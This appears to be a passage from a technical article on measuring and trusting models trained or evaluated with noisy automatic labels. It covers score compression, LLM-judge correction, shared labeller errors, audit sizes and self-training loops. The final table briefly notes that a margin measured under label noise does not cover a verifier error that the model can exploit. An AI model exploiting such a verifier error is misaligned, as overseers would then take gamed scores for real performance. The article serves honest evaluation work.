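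| Replaced share (r) | Measured score if A is 95% | Measured score if A is 30% | Labels needed to estimate A to within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 30% | 460 |
| 0.5 | 52.5% | 20% | 9,600 |
| 0.8 | 27% | 14% | 47,000 |
| 0.9 | 18.5% | 12% | 145,000 |
| 0.95 | 14.3% | 11% | 470,000 |

The last column assumes A = 95% and a 95% confidence level. At r = 0.95, a collapse from 95% to 30% lowers the measured score by only about 3 points. With 1,000 held-out labels, chance can move the score by 2 points in either direction, so the developer could easily miss the collapse.

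Rearranging the formula gives A = (M − r/K)/(1 − r), but calculating A this way requires an accurate value of r. Suppose the measured score is 14.25% and the true r is 0.95, so that A is 95%. A developer who believes r is 0.94 would calculate A as 81%, and one who believes it is 0.96 would get an impossible 116%.

*Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) gives a guarantee for noisy validation sets. It assumes that each input has a single, unambiguous class, that label errors depend only on that class and that the correct label is always the most common. A classifier's true error is then at most the gap between its accuracy on the noisy labels and the highest accuracy possible on them, divided by the correct label's smallest lead in probability over any other label. The paper calculates that, with 1,000 held-out labels,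 chance inflates the measured accuracy by at most 4.8 points with 99% confidence. If a fraction r of labels is replaced uniformly at random, the lead is 1 − r. The validation set is therefore useful at r = 0.2, where this allowance adds 6 points to the limit on the true error, but almost worthless at r = 0.95, where it adds 96 points.

If the errors depend on the input, the score can also rank models wrongly. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021) describes two image classifiers trained and validated on labels with 40% input-dependent errors. One was 65.8% accurate on clean labels and scored 46.5% on the noisy ones. The other was 69.9% accurate on clean labels but scored 45.9% on the noisy ones. For uniform errors at the same rate, the formula predicts scores of 41.0% and 43.3%, which would rank the models correctly. The weaker model exceeded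 its predicted score by more, probably because it had learned more of the mistakes that the validation labels also contained.

### From agreement to accuracy

Even an exact value of A measures only agreement with automatic labels, which may be wrong. Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong and a model agrees with 80% of them all. The model could be right every time, if it disagrees only with the wrong labels. It could also be right 60% of the time, if it copies every wrong label and makes mistakes on another 20% of the examples.

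RVL-CDIP shows how large this difference can be. The best reported score on it is 98.8%. About 9% of its labels are wrong, not counting pages that fit several categories, so a model that labeled every page correctly would score at most about 91%. If the test set has the same error rate as the whole collection, the top model must reproduce at least 87% of the wrong labels. 35% of the test pages have a near-duplicate in the training set, which makes wrong labels easier to reproduce.

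To recover true accuracy, a developer needs some answers that people have checked. When a language model judges another model's answers, let φ and ψ again be the rates at which it accepts correct and wrong ones. If it accepts a share p of all the answers, the true accuracy is

(p − ψ)/(φ − ψ).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction and estimates both rates from a calibration set. The correction divides by Youden's index, J, so mistakes in the estimated rates change the result more when the judge is weak. For a model that is 60% accurate and a judge with a φ of 0.8, overestimating ψ by 5 points lowers the result by about 4 points if ψ is 0.3 and by 40 points if ψ is 0.7.

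A calibration may not carry over to another model either. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested judges on multiple-choice biology questions. One judge had a J of 0.38 on a Qwen model's answers but only 0.09 on a Gemma model's. In one comparison, using the same calibration for both models produced a confident result in the wrong direction. Checking whether models can share a calibration takes human labels for each model, which reduces the amount of labeling saved.

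### When labellers share their errors

Without human labels, developers often compare several automatic labellers. If two labellers each make independent mistakes on a fraction e of yes/no examples, they agree on (1 − e)² + e² of the examples. An agreement rate of 82% therefore implies a 10% error rate for each.

This calculation underestimates the error rate when the labellers share mistakes. Suppose both labellers are always wrong on the same tenth of the examples, and each is wrong at random on 10% of the rest. They agree on about 84% of the examples, which seems to imply an error rate of 9%, but each labeller's real error rate is 19%.

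All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels made the same mistake. The test set contains 54 placeholder pages with the message "image not available online", which belong to no category. Every classifier called all 54 pages advertisements, including the 11 pages with other labels, because most of these pages in the collection are labeled as advertisements. Another classifier trained on the same data would probably have done the same. Larson and Leach warn that software for finding label errors works poorly on this dataset because it relies on a model that has learned the same mistakes.

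Using different models reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. SALUS, a system built by Zhou and colleagues, asks language models from several developers to answer each BIRD question and looks for cases where they contradict the reference query. As an illustration, Zhou and colleagues calculate that if four models are each right 65% of the time and make independent mistakes, the chance that all four are wrong and agree is at most 1.5%. But if a badly worded question misleads all the models in the same way, adding a fifth doesn't help. On 298 tasks that people had checked, SALUS achieved an F1 score of 0.92, compared with 0.89 for a majority vote (F1 balances missed errors against false alarms). Agreement is therefore a good way to find suspicious labels, but measuring its accuracy still required human checks.

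Datasets can share errors as well. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) traces mistakes in language-model benchmarks to mechanical labelling rules and to older datasets that later ones copied. Land looks for questions that stronger models get "wrong" more often than weaker models do. Of the questions this method flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. The method would miss a wrong label that the strongest models have learned to reproduce.

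### How much weak supervision relies on clean labels

Many methods for learning from weak labels also use a validation set with clean labels to choose training settings and decide when to stop. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, tested five such methods on eight English text datasets with labels from simple rules. When the researchers validated with the rules' labels instead of clean ones, the methods barely beat the rules and did no better than with randomly chosen settings.

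Here the same rules labelled the training and validation examples, so a model that copied the rules' mistakes got a higher validation score. This does not contradict the theory that noisy validation sets are reliable, because that theory assumes errors that depend only on the class.

About 30 clean examples per class were usually enough to choose good settings. But once about 10 per class were available, training directly on them worked better on most of the datasets. On OntoNotes, where the task is to find names in text, this took 400 clean sentences, only 0.3% of the number with weak labels. When a model was trained first on the weak labels and then on 50 clean examples per class, the weak labels improved the results by less than 1% on six of the eight datasets.

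In *Stronger Than You Think*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) replied that these benchmarks were too easy. They wrote better rules and chose harder tasks, such as sorting bank customers' questions into 77 types. On two datasets, models trained only on clean labels needed more than 1,000 of them to match methods that also used weak labels. On a third, about unfair contract terms, even using all the available clean labels wasn't enough.

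The reply makes a good case that weak labels can save a lot of human work on difficult tasks. But Zhang, Cai and colleagues also used clean validation labels to decide when to stop training. The two papers reach different conclusions about how many human labels weak supervision replaces, and neither shows that it works without any human labels.

### How large an audit has to be

A small audit can put a useful upper limit on the label error rate. If a fraction e of all labels is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n random checks is (1 − e)^n. With n = 300, this chance is 5% when e is about 1%, so finding no errors shows with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes with no errors found, the limit is roughly 3/n, or about 10% for 30 checks and 0.1% for 3,000. One error in 300 checks raises the limit to 1.6%, and three errors raise it to 2.6%.

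Auditing the labels bounds their error rate, but people have to check the model's answers to new inputs to measure its accuracy. If the model is right about 95% of the time, checking 300 answers measures its accuracy to within 2.5 percentage points. By the formula for M, matching that precision at r = 0.95 with ten classes would take about 310,000 noisy labels, which would still measure only the model's agreement with the original automatic labels.

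Rare classes need their own samples. A class that makes up 1% of the data contributes about three examples to a random sample of 300. If all three labels are correct, the error rate for that class could still be as high as 63%. Checking 300 examples from each of 16 classes takes 4,800 checks, which is much less work than labelling a training set.

The calculation also assumes that the auditors recognise every error. In an earlier audit of RVL-CDIP, Larson and colleagues sampled 1,000 training pages from each category. Their estimates of the error rate were 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points below the rates the full review later found, more than the 0.4 points they had allowed for chance. Larson and Leach suggest that people who review a whole category see more borderline cases, and that some patterns become visible only across many pages.

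### Does tolerance justify trust?

The argument for trusting a model trained on weak labels is that it has a safety margin. If it works just as well after an experimenter replaces 80% of its labels, it should cope with the 10% or 20% that are wrong in practice.

The counterargument is that the safety margin shrinks even while accuracy stays flat, because every replacement reduces the correct label's lead. A developer who watches only accuracy can't tell whether a system has a large margin left or is close to failing.

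Both arguments describe the same curve correctly. Which is more useful depends on whether the changes a system encounters in use resemble random replacement.

If a labeller gets worse, a learner's accuracy on one kind of input can fall from 100% to 0% while it agrees with the labels just as often. Suppose the learner has 10,000 yes/no labels for that kind of input and follows the majority. When 45% of the labels are wrong, it gives the right answer and agrees with 55% of them. When 55% are wrong, it gives the wrong answer and still agrees with 55% of them.

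Correcting for known errors only helps while the error rates stay the same. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, trained AI agents to operate a computer, with another model judging the final screenshot. They estimated the judge's error rates on separate tasks with known outcomes and used them to correct the rewards. On a set of macOS tasks, training with corrected rewards raised the success rate from 8.4% to 20.3%, compared with 14.9% after training with uncorrected rewards. They warn that as an agent improves, it reaches new screens, where the judge may make different mistakes.

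The relationship between inputs and labels can also change while the labels stay the same. In *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift*, Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied CRISPR-Cas13d, a tool that reduces the activity of chosen genes. Nobody had directly measured how well it worked, so they used a proxy label, the change in RNA levels between day 2 and day 7 in one type of human cell. Linear models predicted this label from the RNA levels on a single day. The table shows R², the share of variation in the labels that a model explains. A negative R² means the model did worse than always predicting the average.

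| Training data | Test data | R² | R² with stricter labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 2 | Day 2, same cell type | 0.356 | 0.051 |
| Day 2, another cell type | Day 2 | 0.331 | −0.227 |
| Day 2 | Day 7, same cell type | −0.145 | 0.006 |

With the original labels, the model did well on data from the day it was trained on and transferred to another cell type, but it failed completely at other time points. More complex models failed too. A noise test on the day-2 data couldn't have predicted this.

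However, the label is partly calculated from the day-2 measurements, so some of the early success may be built in. When Shoeibi and colleagues ran a stricter version, with labels calculated from different RNA molecules than those in the test, little of that success remained. The study therefore gives a clear reason not to rely on scores from a single setting, but weaker evidence that a good predictor broke down. A check that needed no clean labels showed that the pattern had disappeared by day 7, when the correlation between RNA level and label was zero, compared with −0.47 on day 2.

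A model can fail on a rare class, such as the otters in the earlier photo collection, while its overall accuracy barely changes. A curve for each class would show this failure, so the argument for trust holds for any class the developer measures separately.

**Retraining on a model's own outputs.** In *Learning from Synthetic Data*, Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026) analyse a model that learns in rounds. In each round, the latest model labels a share α of the new examples and the rest get correct labels, but the learner can't tell which are which. They prove that a learner that picks the rule disagreeing with the fewest labels can stop improving once α exceeds one half, even when the task is just to find a cut-off point on a line. This is because, when α is above one half, most new labels are wrong wherever the latest model is wrong. Other algorithms can keep improving for any α below 1, if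 computing time is not a constraint.

Small losses can build up when each model learns from the previous model's labels and no new correct labels are added. As a hypothetical example, suppose coin tosses replace a share r of a set of correct yes/no labels, and the first model learns from the result. That model then labels new data, coin tosses again replace a share r of the labels, and the next model learns from those. Each model predicts by majority vote among 100 similar examples.

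| Round | Accuracy, r = 0.80 | Accuracy, r = 0.85 | Accuracy, r = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 94% | 84% |
| 2 | 97% | 91% | 75% |
| 3 | 97% | 89% | 69% |
| 5 | 97% | 87% | 62% |
| 10 | 97% | 87% | 54% |

At r = 0.80, each vote removes nearly all the errors that the previous model passed on, so accuracy settles at 97%. At r = 0.90, each model passes on more errors than the next can remove, and accuracy drifts towards the level of guessing. The boundary between these two outcomes is at about r = 0.87 in this example. A developer who tested only one round at r = 0.90 would see an accuracy of 84% and might consider it acceptable. Measuring agreement with held-out labels from the loop would hardly help to detect the decline, since agreement only falls from 53% to 50%.

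The loop relies on each model's mistakes being scattered among similar inputs. If a model makes the same mistake on a whole group of them, the next vote confirms it, and errors can build up at any value of r.

### Adding random labels deliberately

A developer can measure how much random error a system tolerates before relying on it:

1. Hold out some of the automatic labels and leave them uncorrupted.
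2. Replace a share r of the training labels with uniform random draws and train as usual. Levels of 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 0.94 work well, because each step roughly halves the label margin.
3. Train several times at each level and score every model on the held-out labels, overall and for each class.
4. Choose an acceptable loss in advance, such as two points, and add more levels around the point where the loss exceeds it.
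5. Have people check a few hundred of the uncorrupted model's answers, with separate samples for important rare classes.

Because the held-out labels are unchanged, the model's score on them is A, without the compression in the formula for M. Steps 1 to 4 need no human labels and show where the model stops reproducing the automatic labels. Step 5 shows whether the model learned the right answers from those labels.

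Suppose a task has two classes, 10% of the original labels are wrong at random, and accuracy starts to fall at r = 0.8, when 42% of the labels are wrong. The system should therefore tolerate an increase in random errors from 10% to about 42%, if nothing else changes. By the data rule, only 4% of the original evidence remains at r = 0.8, so the system should also work with about 4% of its training data.

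The developer can test that prediction by training on a random 4% of the examples. If this works much better than training on all of them at r = 0.8, the model is probably memorising wrong labels, and stopping earlier may help. The two reserves also depend on each other, so with half the data, the fall should start at an r of about 0.72 instead of 0.8.

The measured margin applies to some changes but not to others:

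| Change | Does the margin cover it? |
|---|---|
| More random errors | Yes, up to the measured level |
| Less training data | Roughly, by the data rule |
| Mistakes already in the automatic labels | No, the model can reproduce them at every r |
| New errors that favour one wrong answer | No, they can mislead the model at a much lower overall error rate |
| Rare classes | Only those with their own scores |
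| A later period or a different population | No |
| Retraining on the model's own outputs | Only for as many rounds as the developer tested |
| A verifier error that the model can exploit | No |

A second test can imitate systematic errors that a developer can foresee. On RVL-CDIP, for example, the developer could relabel a growing share of memos as letters, or change the label of every page that contains a certain phrase. Each test measures tolerance only for the error it imitates. People have to keep checking fresh samples of the model's answers to find errors nobody foresaw, especially after the labeller, the inputs or the model changes.
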